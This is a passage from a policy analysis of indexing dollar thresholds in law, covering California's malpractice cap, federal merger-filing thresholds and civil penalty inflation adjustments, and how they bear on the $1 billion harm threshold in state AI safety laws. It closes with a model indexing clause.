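
### The deal of 2022

Another initiative, the Fairness for Injured Patients Act, qualified for the November 2022 ballot. It would have adjusted the cap for all inflation since 1975 and let juries exceed it when a patient died or suffered a permanent injury. Doctors and insurers now had to weigh a compromise against the risk of no firm cap in the most expensive cases. The California Medical Association told its members that the measure "could obliterate existing safeguards".

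The two sides negotiated a bill instead. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 35 (Reyes)* (2022) lists the trial lawyers' association and the coalition that defended MICRA as joint sponsors and reports no known opponents. The initiative's backer agreed to withdraw it once the bill became law. Newsom signed AB 35 on May 23, less than four weeks after the compromise text appeared.

AB 35 gave each side something besides the new caps. It raised the most a lawyer can keep from a $1 million recovery from about $222,000 to $330,000 if the case ends after the patient has filed suit. Doctors gained a rule that apologies and admissions of fault they make to patients before a lawsuit can't be used in later proceedings.

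### The new caps

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 35* (2022) sets separate caps for injury and death. Until 2033, the injury cap rises by $40,000 every January and the death cap by $50,000. Both then rise by 2 percent a year.

| Year | Injury | Death |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, old law | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 2023 | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| 2026 | $470,000 | $650,000 |
| 2033 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
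| 2034 | $765,000 | $1,020,000 |

A patient can recover up to the cap from each of three groups: the doctors and other providers, the hospitals, and unaffiliated providers or hospitals that made a separate mistake elsewhere. In 2023, the family of a patient who died could therefore recover at most $1.5 million, slightly more than the old cap would have been if indexed to inflation. But most of the increase depends on having defendants in more than one group. Against a single doctor, the 2023 injury cap was worth about a quarter of the 1975 cap's original value, and the death cap about a third. If inflation averages 3 percent, the injury cap in 2033 will be worth about two fifths of that value, and the death cap just over half.

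AB 35 also raised the size of award at which either side can demand payment in installments, from $50,000 to $250,000. The increase made up for most of the inflation since 1975, but the bill does not provide for future adjustments to the new amount.

### What a fixed 2 percent does

The statute describes the 2 percent increase as an adjustment for inflation, and the committee wrote that it would keep the caps from falling behind again. It will do so only if inflation averages 2 percent or less. After t years with inflation of i, the share of real value that remains is

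(1.02 / (1 + i))^t

The table applies this to the 2033 caps.

| Inflation | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 47 years | After 47 years with no increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| 3% | 91% | 82% | 63% | 25% |
| 5% | 75% | 56% | 26% | 10% |

After 2033, the $750,000 injury cap rises 2 percent a year. Twenty years later, it would be worth $617,000 in 2033 dollars if inflation averaged 3 percent, and $420,000 if it averaged 5 percent. At 1 percent inflation, the cap would gain about a fifth in real value. California's yearly inflation exceeded 2 percent in about 40 of the 50 years to 2025, so the cap is more likely to lose value than to gain it. If the 1975 law had included a 2 percent yearly increase, the cap would have reached $634,000 by 2022, less than half of what it would have been if indexed to inflation.

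A fixed percentage has two advantages over an index. An insurer pricing a policy today can calculate the cap for 2040 exactly, which matters when lawsuits take years to settle, and nobody has to choose or publish an index.

### Did the frozen cap do its job?

The California Supreme Court upheld the original cap in 1985, partly because legislators could reasonably have wanted a more stable basis for insurance rates. In Chan's case, the doctor's actuary argued that the cap had held down premiums since 1975 and that rates would probably rise without it. The legislative analyst, who had no stake in the dispute, also expected Proposition 46 to raise malpractice costs, by 5 to 25 percent. Because these costs were about 2 percent of health spending, the increase would have directly raised total health spending by at most 0.5 percent. The analyst expected changes in how doctors practice to add another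 0.1 to 1 percent to total health spending.

Chan's actuary instead credited Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988 and which makes insurers justify their rates. Premiums rose by an average of 14 percent a year until then and by 1 percent a year afterward. But this comparison can't settle which law slowed premiums. Insurers could not be sure until 1985 that the cap would survive in court, and it kept shrinking in real terms after 1988, so both laws may have helped.

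The need for stability justifies a predictable cap, but AB 35's schedule of increases is just as predictable as a frozen amount. Freezing the cap cut real compensation every year, and the legislature never voted on whether patients should receive the equivalent of $46,000.

Defenders can answer that the legislature understood the effect of fixing the cap in dollars. Consumer prices rose by 11.1 percent in 1974 and 9.1 percent in 1975, so legislators can hardly have overlooked inflation when they wrote the cap. Chief Justice Rose Bird warned in her 1985 dissent that inflation would erode it. Banke concluded that the debate belonged to "the Legislature and state electorate", and voters did consider the cap in 2014. This is a good reason for judges to leave the amount alone, but a weaker defense of the amount itself, because legislators who accepted a fixed cap in 1975 did not decide what it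 should be worth in 2022.

### What this means for the $1 billion threshold

Three years after AB 35, the same legislature put a $1 billion harm threshold in SB 53 without even a 2 percent annual increase. If the threshold loses value as fast as the malpractice cap did, it will be worth $184 million in 2025 dollars by 2072, and the implied exchange rate will be $3.7 million per casualty. A developer could not count on a court to prevent this, since a judge who followed *Stinnett* would not adjust the $1 billion for inflation.

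A 2 percent yearly increase would prevent much of the loss. With 3 percent inflation, the threshold would be worth $823 million after twenty years, compared with $554 million if it stayed fixed. Adding the yearly increase now would also be easier than restoring the lost value later. Negotiators in 2022 started from $250,000, so even a cap far below its original real value looked like a large increase. In twenty years, raising the AI threshold to $1.8 billion might likewise look like an 80 percent increase, even though it would only make up for inflation.

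However, different groups may gain from a delay in updating the harm threshold. Insurers wanted the malpractice cap to keep shrinking in real terms, while delay on the harm threshold favors people who want the law to cover more incidents and gives the industry a reason to seek an update. A 47-year freeze is therefore less likely, unless developers find the extra risk assessments too minor to lobby about.

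SB 53's $1 million penalty cap is more like the malpractice cap, because developers gain as its real value shrinks. But the attorney general brings the penalty cases, so no group of private lawyers stands to earn more from a higher cap. Californians could still use a ballot measure to pressure the legislature to raise the cap, as they did in 2022. New Yorkers have no such process for changing their state's penalties.

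## Merger filings and civil penalties: what two federal formulas track

California's malpractice caps will eventually rise by a fixed 2 percent a year. Congress has instead tied some federal amounts to published statistics, including two in US merger law. The minimum size of deal that companies must report to the government is adjusted for changes in national output, while the fine for failing to report a deal is adjusted for changes in consumer prices.

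### The merger threshold follows output

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large merger. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials consider whether the deal would harm competition. In December 2000 Congress set the lowest deal-size threshold for a filing at $50 million. Deals above $200 million needed a filing whatever the size of the companies, and deals between the two amounts needed one only if the companies were large enough.

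The FTC adjusts all these amounts every year by the change in gross national product (GNP). GNP measures what a country's residents earn from production anywhere in the world, while GDP measures production within the country's borders. Profits from a Japanese carmaker's factory in Ohio count toward US GDP but not US GNP. The two US totals are within about 2 percent of each other, so it makes little difference which one a formula uses.

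Under the provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the FTC always compares the latest fiscal year with the one that ended on September 30, 2003:

T_t = $50 million × (GNP_t / GNP_2003)

The first adjustment, in 2005, raised the threshold to $53.1 million, according to Mondaq's *Hart-Scott-Rodino amendments second indexing of filing thresholds* (2006). The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets the 2026 threshold at $133.9 million, which is 2.678 times the original $50 million.

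CPI indexing would have produced a much lower figure. The monthly values that US Inflation Calculator lists average 183.1 for the 2003 base year and 320.0 for the year to September 2025, so

$50 million × (320.0 / 183.1) = $87.4 million

The other $46.5 million comes from real growth. Consumer prices rose by a factor of 1.748 and GNP by a factor of 2.678, so GNP grew 53 percent after adjusting for consumer inflation, or about 2 percent a year. Official figures for real growth are somewhat higher because they use a broader price index that has risen more slowly than the CPI. In 2026 a $100 million merger needs no filing, but under CPI indexing it might have needed one.

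Neither calculation adjusts for inflation before the base year. Consumer prices rose about 5 percent between late 2000 and fiscal 2003, and no later update has accounted for that increase.

For merger filing fees, Congress tied the deal-size thresholds between brackets to GNP and the fees themselves to the CPI. Both adjustments start from a base year that ended in September 2022. Since then the thresholds have risen by 17.4 percent and the largest fee by 9.3 percent, from $2.25 million to $2.46 million.

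### The penalty follows consumer prices

The U.S. Code still gives the maximum penalty for breaking the merger-filing rules as $10,000 a day, the amount Congress chose in 1976. The maximum in force is $53,088 a day, because a separate law, the Federal Civil Penalties Inflation Adjustment Act Improvements Act of 2015, requires agencies to raise their civil penalties every January in line with the CPI.

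A 1990 law had already required adjustments, but only every four years. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) said that law's 10 percent cap on increases contributed to the decline in penalties' real value. OMB's *Implementation of the Federal Civil Penalties Inflation Adjustment Act Improvements Act* (2016) explains how agencies made a one-time catch-up adjustment. They took the last amount set outside the 1990 law and adjusted it for the rise in the CPI from October of the year it was set to October 2015. The increase was capped at 150 percent of the penalty in force on November 2, 2015, so the new penalty could be at most 2.5 times that amount.

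The penalty for merger-filing violations was $16,000 a day by then. FTC's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2016) gives the calculation:

Full catch-up: $10,000 × 4.10774 = $41,077
Limit: $16,000 × 2.5 = $40,000

The FTC had to use the lower figure. The limit reduced this penalty by less than 3 percent, but it reduced some older ones far more. In 1914, Congress set the fine for failing to file certain reports with the FTC at $100. A full adjustment for inflation would have raised it to $2,355, but the limit kept it at $525 because the fine in force in 2015 was only $210. The yearly adjustments now keep the fine's real value at about 22 percent of what it was in 1914.

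After the catch-up, each year's adjustment starts from the previous year's penalty:

new penalty = old penalty × (latest October CPI / previous October CPI)

The FTC (2017) used this formula to raise the merger penalty from $40,000 to $40,654. After the high inflation of 2021, the FTC (2022) raised it from $43,792 to $46,517. OMB's *Implementation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2025* (Young, 2024) gave the multiplier as 315.664 / 307.671, or 1.02598, which brought the penalty to $53,088.

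GAO's *Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026), a yearly review by Congress's audit office, found that all 49 agencies it examined had calculated the 2025 inflation adjustment correctly, although one had not published its new penalty amounts by the end of the year.

The 2015 law covers most federal civil penalties with a dollar amount, except those in tax and tariff law. It doesn't cover penalty caps in state AI laws, or thresholds of any kind. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, agencies would probably have to raise its civil penalties every January, while its $1 billion harm threshold stayed the same.

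### The missing October

The penalty formula depends on the October index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics never published for 2025 because of that autumn's government shutdown.

OMB issued instructions on April 17, 2026, three months after the deadline for the January adjustment. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, OMB director Vought (2026) told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts. Vought reasoned that the law requires October data and provides no alternative, so agencies had no authority to use another method and would risk lawsuits if they tried.

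The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, had already raised its penalties on January 14 by comparing prices in November 2025 with those in November 2024. It reversed the increase in May, according to its *Civil Monetary Penalties--2026 Adjustment* (2026). The Labor Department also cancelled its adjustment in a Federal Register notice (2026).

The Treasury faced the same gap but had a rule for it, because payments on its inflation-protected bonds depend on the CPI for each month. The rule extends the latest available 12-month change by one month:

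324.800 × (324.800 / 315.301)^(1/12) = 325.604

The first number is the index for September 2025, and the last is the substitute that the Treasury announced for October. Investors could work out the substitute in advance. Tipswatch's *Nov. 13, 2025* (2025), a post on a website about these bonds, had predicted about 325.6.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis used another method for its spending statistics, averaging the September and November figures for each missing price series, WKZO reported. Averaging the whole index for those two months gives 324.461. The table shows what the merger penalty would have been under each method.

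| Method | Increase for 2026 | Maximum penalty per day |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's instruction | None | $53,088 |
| November compared with November | 2.74% | $54,540 |
| Average of September and November | 2.79% | $54,567 |
| Treasury's substitute | 3.15% | $54,760 |

The three substitutes produce penalties within $220 of each other, while cancelling the adjustment left the penalty at least $1,450 lower than any of them. OMB's reading of the law is reasonable, since Congress specified October. But the missing October figure, which economists could estimate to within half a percent, had the same effect on penalties as a year without inflation.

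The problem may recur in January 2027, when the adjustment should compare October 2026 with October 2025, the missing month. If OMB reads the law as strictly as before, it will have to cancel this adjustment too. Agencies could then next compare October 2027 with October 2026.

Consumer prices rose 6.9 percent between October 2024 and October 2026, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Since each adjustment builds on the previous penalty, later adjustments would never make up for that inflation. OMB might interpret the law differently, or Congress could add a rule for missing data.

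Like the VSL formula, the merger formula would recover from a missed year because it calculates each adjustment from a base year. The 2025 shutdown did not affect it, since the fiscal year it measures ended the day before the shutdown began. The FTC published the new thresholds on January 16, 2026, and they took effect in February. In 2019, after a winter shutdown, the new thresholds did not take effect until April 3. Companies used the old ones for a few more weeks, but the delay had no lasting effect on the amounts.

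### A $1 billion threshold set in 2000

If Congress had defined a catastrophe in 2000 as more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, the merger formula would have raised the dollar threshold to $2.678 billion. The FTC's notice includes this conversion because the agency also adjusts a $1 billion amount in its merger rules.

The penalty formula would have given

$1 billion × 1.36689 × (315.664 / 237.838) = $1.814 billion

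The first multiplier is OMB's catch-up from October 2000 to October 2015. The fraction combines the nine yearly adjustments from 2017 to 2025.

| Adjustment | Threshold in December 2026 | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Penalty formula, stopped at the 2025 amount | $1.814 billion | $36.3 million |
| CPI through October 2026 | $1.940 billion | $38.8 million |
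| Merger formula | $2.678 billion | $53.6 million |

A CPI formula keeps the threshold's buying power constant. An attack that did $1.5 billion of damage today would amount to about $770 million in 2000 prices, so it would fall below the adjusted threshold, just as the same damage would have in 2000. Without the adjustment, the law would count it as a catastrophe.

The merger formula raises the threshold roughly in line with national output, so as the economy grows in real terms, it takes more real damage to reach the threshold. The $2.678 billion threshold is about $1.38 billion in 2000 prices. An attack that did $2.2 billion of damage today would exceed a CPI-indexed threshold but not this one, even though it would have been a catastrophe by the standard of 2000. If AI speeds up growth, more attacks would fall between the two thresholds.

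Tying merger filing thresholds to GNP makes sense because a $50 million deal matters less to competition in a larger economy. Using the CPI for penalties is harder to justify if the aim is deterrence. A company's revenue tends to grow with the economy, so a fine that only keeps up with inflation becomes a smaller share of that revenue. Because of the 2015 law, the FTC's merger penalty has at least kept most of its value since 2016.

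### Revised, falling and discontinued statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats CPI figures that are not seasonally adjusted as final when it publishes them, but estimates of output are revised for years. Each time the FTC applies the merger formula, it compares the latest GNP figures with those for 2003, so an error in one year's estimate disappears from the threshold once the data improve. A formula that multiplied last year's threshold by one year's GNP growth could make the error permanent.

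The merger threshold can also fall. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that it rises in most years but not in recessions. In 2021, after the pandemic recession, it fell from $94 million to $92 million. A harm threshold tied to GNP would also fall after a recession, so it would cover slightly smaller attacks.

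Penalties don't fall when prices do. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw defines the adjustment as the percentage "(if any)" by which one October's CPI exceeds the previous October's. As a result, a penalty can rise more than prices over time. If the index fell from 100 to 95 and then returned to 100, a $1 million penalty would stay the same in the first year and rise to $1.053 million in the second, even though prices were back where they started. OMB's catch-up table suggests that this has rarely mattered, since the CPI was only 0.2 percent lower in October 2009 than a year earlier. It could matter more if AI made prices fall for several years.

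A formula can also remain in law after the statistic it uses is discontinued. Congress wrote the GNP formula in 1990 for a different antitrust rule, which restricts people from serving as directors of two competing companies. That rule's threshold has risen from $10 million to $54.4 million, according to the FTC (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis made GDP its main measure of output in 1991, but it still publishes GNP, so both antitrust formulas work. If the bureau stopped publishing GNP, the FTC might have to leave its thresholds unchanged, as agencies did with their penalties in 2026, unless Congress let it use GDP.

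## Formula, agency or legislature: what the cases show

Dollar amounts in law have mostly kept their value when a statute required officials to update them and named the statistic to use. Amounts that changed only if someone chose to act have a mixed record, and several lost most of their value.

| Amount | Who updates it | Measure | How often | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws, $1 billion harm threshold | Legislatures | None | No schedule | No change since 2025 |
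| SB 1047, $500 million harm threshold | Formula | California CPI | Yearly | Governor vetoed the bill |
| FRONTIER Act, coverage thresholds | Commerce Department | Judgment, increases only | Review at least every two years | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, $1 billion harm threshold | Congress | None | No schedule | Not law |
| Transportation VSL | Department of Transportation | CPI and real median earnings | Yearly | $9.1 million for 2012, $14.2 million for 2025 |
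| Billion-dollar disaster list | NOAA, then Climate Central | CPI, applied to past losses | With each new edition | Disasters per year rose sevenfold from the 1980s |
| Gas pipeline reports, $50,000 | PHMSA | CPI since 2021 | Yearly since 2021 | No change from 1984 to 2021, then $149,700 by 2025 |
| Nuclear accident test, $5 million | NRC | None | Never | Lost almost 90% of its value since 1968 |
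| Reactor contributions, $63 million | NRC | CPI | At least every five years | About $158 million in 2023 |
| Malpractice cap, $250,000 | Legislature | Fixed steps since 2023, then 2% | Yearly since 2023 | Lost 82% of its value in 47 years |
| Merger filings, $50 million | FTC | GNP | Yearly | $133.9 million in 2026 |
| Merger-filing penalty, $10,000 a day | FTC | CPI | Yearly since 2016 | $53,088, with no increase in 2026 |

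Agencies with discretion over updates have had both good and bad results. The Department of Transportation kept its VSL current, while the NRC left its accident test unchanged for 58 years. Federal bank regulators said in 2019 that they planned to review the size thresholds in their capital rules periodically, but the *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) complains that the thresholds have not changed since. The Bank Policy Institute (2025), a trade group, calculated that one of them, set at $700 billion, would be $969 billion if it had grown with nominal GDP.

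### What should stay the same?

Indexing is often defended as a way to keep a policy the same while circumstances change, but it does so only by some chosen metric. Shaviro (2017) makes this point in *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same?* and adds that it can be surprisingly hard to identify what one wants to preserve. Indexing an AI harm threshold could preserve at least three different things. Using the CPI would preserve the buying power of $1 billion, and using nominal GDP would preserve its share of the economy. The VSL formula would preserve its ratio to the value the Department of Transportation places on reducing risks to life, so the threshold would stay equivalent to preventing 70 deaths.

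The next table compares them from 2025 to 2035, again with 2.5 percent inflation and 0.3 percent population growth a year. Output per person grows by 1 percent a year in the ordinary scenario and 10 percent in the fast one. In the fast scenario, for example:

CPI: $1 billion × 1.025^10 = $1.28 billion
VSL formula: $1 billion × (1.025 × 1.10)^10 = $3.32 billion
Nominal GDP: $1 billion × (1.025 × 1.10 × 1.003)^10 = $3.42 billion

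| Rule | Ordinary growth, 2035 | In 2025 dollars | Fast growth, 2035 | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | $1.00 billion | $0.78 billion | $1.00 billion | $0.78 billion |
| CPI | $1.28 billion | $1.00 billion | $1.28 billion | $1.00 billion |
| VSL formula, earnings keep pace with output | $1.41 billion | $1.10 billion | $3.32 billion | $2.59 billion |
| VSL formula, real earnings flat | $1.28 billion | $1.00 billion | $1.28 billion | $1.00 billion |
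| Nominal GDP | $1.46 billion | $1.14 billion | $3.42 billion | $2.67 billion |

With ordinary growth, the formulas stay within $180 million of one another after ten years. Estimates of the damage from a single attack can easily differ by more than that, so a legislature that expects ordinary growth could pick any of the formulas. If it expects fast growth, it would have to decide what the threshold is for in order to choose between them.

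The best recent argument for indexing thresholds to GDP comes from banking. Waller (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller*, argued that a bank's importance to the financial system depends on its size relative to the economy. Bank of America was the largest bank in the world in 1930 with $6 billion in assets, but a bank of that size would be a community bank today. Banks grow with the economy because they lend to all parts of it, so if a threshold rises only with prices, they gradually become subject to stricter rules even when their relative size has not changed.

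The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, considered this argument and chose consumer prices. Its reasons, given in *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, were that many of its rules are meant for banks of a certain size, whatever their share of the economy, and that a bank growing quickly in real terms is still growing. It added that GDP follows the business cycle and is often revised. The Federal Reserve's proposal would reduce the effect of the business cycle by using a three-year average. Over the past three decades, nominal GDP rose by 299 percent and the FDIC's chosen price index by 111 percent, so a $1 billion threshold would have become $3.99 billion if indexed to GDP and $2.11 billion if indexed to prices.

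Waller's argument does not carry over well to a harm threshold. In the fast scenario, an attack in 2035 could do twice the damage needed to reach the CPI-indexed threshold and still fall short of the GDP-indexed one. A richer country could rebuild more easily, but legislators are very unlikely to have chosen $1 billion as the point at which a loss endangers the economy, because it is about 0.003 percent of US GDP.

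Waller's complaint about the CPI itself applies better, because the index leaves out equipment that a cyberattack might destroy. Housing, transportation and food make up around half of the index. A broader price index would address this without adding real growth to the adjustment. The Federal Reserve already uses one, the GDP price index, in a rule on the dividends it pays to banks. According to PolicyRisk's *Fed Bumps Bank Dividend Cutoff to $13 Billion*, indexing has raised the rule's $10 billion threshold by 31.8 percent from its 2015 baseline. Consumer prices rose by roughly 37 percent over about the same period, so a $1 billion threshold would have ended up about $50 million higher under the CPI than under the GDP price index.

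The VSL formula makes most sense for someone who thinks 50 casualties and $1 billion should remain equally grave as people come to value safety more. But it would tie the AI threshold to decisions made for other reasons. If the law adopted each new official VSL, a change of method as large as the one in 2013 would raise $1 billion to $1.43 billion at once. Fixing the method in the statute would prevent that, but would also keep the threshold from reflecting better research. With CPI indexing, the ratio would still change, but much more slowly. If real earnings grow by 1 percent a year, the VSL would pass $20 million per casualty around 2060 if that figure were indexed to the CPI, about 25 years later than if it were not.

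An index can also be too erratic to help. *Indexed Regulation*, an economics paper on limits set in proportion to an index such as output, gives a condition for when they do better than fixed ones. Let q be the level that turns out to have been best, x the index, and ρ the correlation between them. CV, the coefficient of variation, is a variable's standard deviation divided by its mean. Indexing is better when, roughly,

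(CV_x / CV_q) / ρ < 2

Suppose the best threshold for 2035 has a CV of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.5 with either index. If the CPI has a CV of 5 percent, the result is 0.5, which favors indexing. If AI makes GDP so uncertain that its CV is 40 percent, the result is 4, which favors a fixed number. These inputs are only illustrative, and "fixed" here means set at a sensible forecast for 2035, which would already allow for expected inflation. Still, the condition suggests that GDP indexing could work worst in the kind of uncertain boom for which people might want it.

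An AI law could use different indexes for its coverage and harm thresholds, for example by raising its revenue threshold with GDP and its harm threshold with consumer prices. Several banks and trade groups told the FDIC that GDP suited thresholds for a company's size and consumer prices suited other thresholds.

### Why politicians give up a popular vote

In *Automatic Government* (1988), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver asked why Congress had indexed so much. By then, more than a third of the federal budget went to programs with indexing provisions. This was odd, because without indexing legislators could vote for higher Social Security benefits in election years and take the credit. Weaver compared debates over six policies, including food stamps, the minimum wage and congressional pay, and concluded that politicians often cared more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit.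 Weaver's article *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* attributes this to voters reacting more strongly to losses than to gains.

A legislator gets little credit for voting to raise an AI harm threshold from $1 billion to $1.3 billion. Opponents could say that the legislature was letting AI do more damage before it counted as a catastrophe. If an attack later did $1.2 billion of damage, the sponsors would have to explain themselves, whereas hardly anyone would blame them for leaving the figure alone. On Weaver's account, legislators would therefore avoid a separate bill to update the threshold, even if they privately agreed with it. If the original law includes a formula that updates the threshold, they don't have to take that vote.

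Penalty caps are different because voters might well like a bill that raised fines on AI companies, so a legislator could prefer to keep the chance to vote for one. Any increase in the cap would then depend on whether the bill could pass despite industry opposition.

Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, also warned that automatic triggers often politicize statistics and make policy harmfully rigid. A CPI formula in an AI law seems unlikely to politicize the CPI much, because far larger sums already depend on it. People do fight over which version to use. Hemel (2020), in *Indexing, Unchained*, for example, describes disputes over whether Social Security and income tax should switch to a "chained" index, which allows for consumers replacing goods whose prices rise. If the chained index rose a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year, a $1 billion threshold would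 be about $31 million lower after ten years. Such slower growth would matter a great deal for pensions but little for an AI law.

Rigidity is the more serious cost for an AI law.

### Should a formula preserve a ratio that nobody defended?

Some of the FDIC's commenters worried that updating old thresholds would perpetuate "outdated or arbitrary policy design choices". The same objection applies to the AI laws' unexplained rate of $20 million per casualty, which a CPI formula would carry forward indefinitely.

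Leaving the number alone doesn't solve this problem, because inflation then produces a new rate every year that nobody has defended either. *Legislating for Good Times and Bad* (Kamin 2017) makes a similar reply to the objection that automatic adjustments entrench past legislators' choices. A legislature that adopts no way of updating the law entrenches drift. A later legislature can also repeal a formula by the same process that created it.

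This reply is persuasive but leaves out a political effect. Weaver observed that indexing tends to keep votes off the agenda. California's malpractice cap lost so much value to inflation that its opponents put it on the ballot twice, and the second attempt forced a deal. If the 1975 law had included CPI indexing, patients would have received more, but there would have been less pressure to ask whether $250,000 was the right amount. Indexing a badly chosen number could therefore make it last longer. The harm is probably modest here, because $20 million per casualty is 1.4 times the current value of a statistical life, which is not an absurd starting point. Someone who thinks 50 casualties are far worse than $1 billion of damage should want the legislature to change the numbers before indexing them.

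The case for legislation is that elected representatives would have to weigh lives against money in public. They could also respond to things no formula can measure. In Kamin's example of a carbon tax, a formula can adjust the tax for changes in emissions, but not easily for new research on how sensitive the climate is. In AI law, a court might decide that lost revenue counts as damage to property. That could push more incidents over the threshold than decades of inflation would, and only a legislature could decide whether to raise the threshold in response.

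But a vote doesn't guarantee an open discussion. California's legislature doubled the implied exchange rate without giving a reason. Legislators can also wait decades to update a number. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) calls a rigid number in a law "interval freezing" and describes a $1,000 limit on campaign contributions that lost more than two thirds of its value between 1976 and 2002, when Congress indexed it. A $200 federal tax from 1934 originally put machine guns beyond most people's means, but by 2023 inflation had reduced it to 5 percent of its original value. The article also argues that no neutral standard can settle when a law needs updating, because one side can call a law outdated while the other calls it stable.

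In both cases inflation loosened or tightened a rule on individuals. It can also extend a government's reach over business, as Meltzer and LaLonde found for labor regulation in *Inflation and the NLRB*. They wrote that any program with a fixed dollar boundary widens in a subtle and unanticipated way. Some legislators who dislike regulation might therefore favor updating an AI harm threshold, and some who like regulation might oppose it.

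Legislatures can also write alarms into law to prompt later action. Kamin distinguishes soft alarms, such as a required report, from loud ones, such as the expiry of a law. Either kind can fail. A 2003 law requires a warning when general tax revenue is on course to pay for 45 percent of Medicare, the health program for older Americans. The warning was issued every year from 2007 to 2013, and Congress passed no law in response. The automatic budget cuts of 2013 were a loud alarm, meant to be so unpleasant that both parties would agree on an alternative, but Congress left them largely in place for three years.

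Kamin concludes that automatic adjustment works best when new information is discrete and legislators can decide on the response in advance. Inflation fits that description well and AI's effect on the economy fits it badly, which suggests adjusting thresholds for prices by formula and for everything else by scheduled vote. Congress is considering a looser combination for banks in the Main Street Capital Access Act, which the House has passed. *End the static around bank asset thresholds* (Mondres, 2026) explains that the Act would set up a process for regulators to study and update thresholds without prescribing one formula.

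### One price index for every state

SB 1047 would have used California's price index. If New York and Illinois also chose local indexes, their shared $1 billion thresholds would soon diverge. Suppose prices rise by 3 percent a year in California's index, 2.6 percent in New York City's and 2.2 percent in Chicago's. After ten years, the thresholds would be $1.34 billion in California, $1.29 billion in New York and $1.24 billion in Illinois. An attack that did $1.3 billion of damage would legally count as a catastrophe in New York and Illinois but not in California.

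Local indexes are also less reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its metropolitan indexes have much larger sampling errors than the national one, and recommends the national average for clauses like this. It publishes no index for New York State or Illinois as a whole, so those states would have to use a city or regional index, or calculate their own.

A local index makes sense for a minimum wage because workers spend most of their pay where they live. The damage from a cyberattack may be spread across the country, and the developer may be somewhere else, so no state's consumer prices are especially relevant to that damage.

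### The rounding trap

Rounding can keep a formula from ever raising a threshold. Suppose a law raises a $1 billion threshold by each year's inflation and rounds to the nearest $100 million, always starting from the last rounded figure. At 3 percent inflation, the first year gives $1.03 billion, which rounds to $1 billion. Each later year starts from $1 billion again and gives the same result.

| Inflation each year | Price level after ten years | Threshold, from last rounded figure | Threshold, from original $1 billion |
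|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | up 34% | $1.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 4.9% | up 61% | $1.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 5.1% | up 64% | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion |

Rounding can also raise the threshold faster than inflation. At 5.1 percent inflation, the first year's adjustment produces $1.051 billion, which rounds up to $1.1 billion. Every later year's figure also rounds up, so the threshold doubles in ten years while prices rise by only 64 percent. SB 1047 also started each adjustment from the previous year's figure, but it rounded to the nearest $100, so the error would have been trivial.

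Congress once set rounding rules that delayed inflation increases for some civil penalties. For penalties above $1,000 and up to $10,000, agencies had to round any increase to the nearest $1,000. A $1,100 penalty therefore stayed the same until the increase reached $500, or 45 percent, and then jumped to $2,100. GAO's *Agencies Unable to Fully Adjust Penalties for Inflation Under Current Law* found that the rules could block an adjustment for 15 years or more at the inflation rates of the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* adds that the law exempted 238 penalties from adjustment.

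Always rounding up creates a different problem, because thresholds can then rise faster than the economy. H.R. 6553, a House bill on bank thresholds, would raise them with nominal GDP every five years and round amounts of $100 billion or more up to the next $50 billion, according to the summary on Congress Docket. If nominal GDP grew by 4 percent a year, a $250 billion threshold would reach $304 billion after five years. The bill would round that up to $350 billion, a 40 percent increase, while GDP would have grown by 22 percent.

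### A model clause

The FDIC has already written a rule for indexing amounts of this size. *Threshold indexing*, in the eCFR, covers several $1 billion and $5 billion thresholds, including those that determine which banks need independent audits. The rule adjusts the thresholds every two years from a fixed baseline, rounds them to two significant digits and never lowers them. The new amounts take effect even if the FDIC fails to publish them.

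The regulation has some weaknesses that an AI law should avoid. It uses the index "as of August 30", although the CPI covers a whole month and the August figure does not come out until mid-September. It has no rule for missing data. It also provides an extra adjustment when inflation exceeds 8 percent in a year, but refers only to the change over those 12 months. Read literally, this provision would multiply the original baseline by one year's inflation and leave out any earlier inflation.

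The following clause is for a state that wants to hold buying power constant:

> (a) The damage threshold is $1,000,000,000 through December 31, 2027. On January 1, 2028, and every second January 1 after that, it changes to the amount under subsection (b).
>
> (b) The amount is $1,000,000,000 multiplied by the index for September of the preceding year, divided by the index for September 2025, and rounded to the nearest $10,000,000. Each calculation starts from $1,000,000,000, not from an earlier adjusted amount.
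>
> (c) "Index" means the national Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers, for all items and without seasonal adjustment, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Both figures must use the same reference base.
>
> (d) If the result is lower than the threshold in force, the threshold does not change.
>
> (e) If the Bureau has not published the September index by November 30, the index for the latest earlier month it has published applies. If the Bureau discontinues the index, the replacement it recommends applies or, if there is none, the price index for personal consumption expenditures. The new index shall be linked to the old one at the last month they share.
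>
> (f) The Department shall publish the threshold and its calculation by December 15. The threshold changes on January 1 even if the Department does not publish them.
>
> (g) The threshold in force when an incident begins applies to that incident. The threshold in force when a developer completes a risk assessment applies to that assessment.
>
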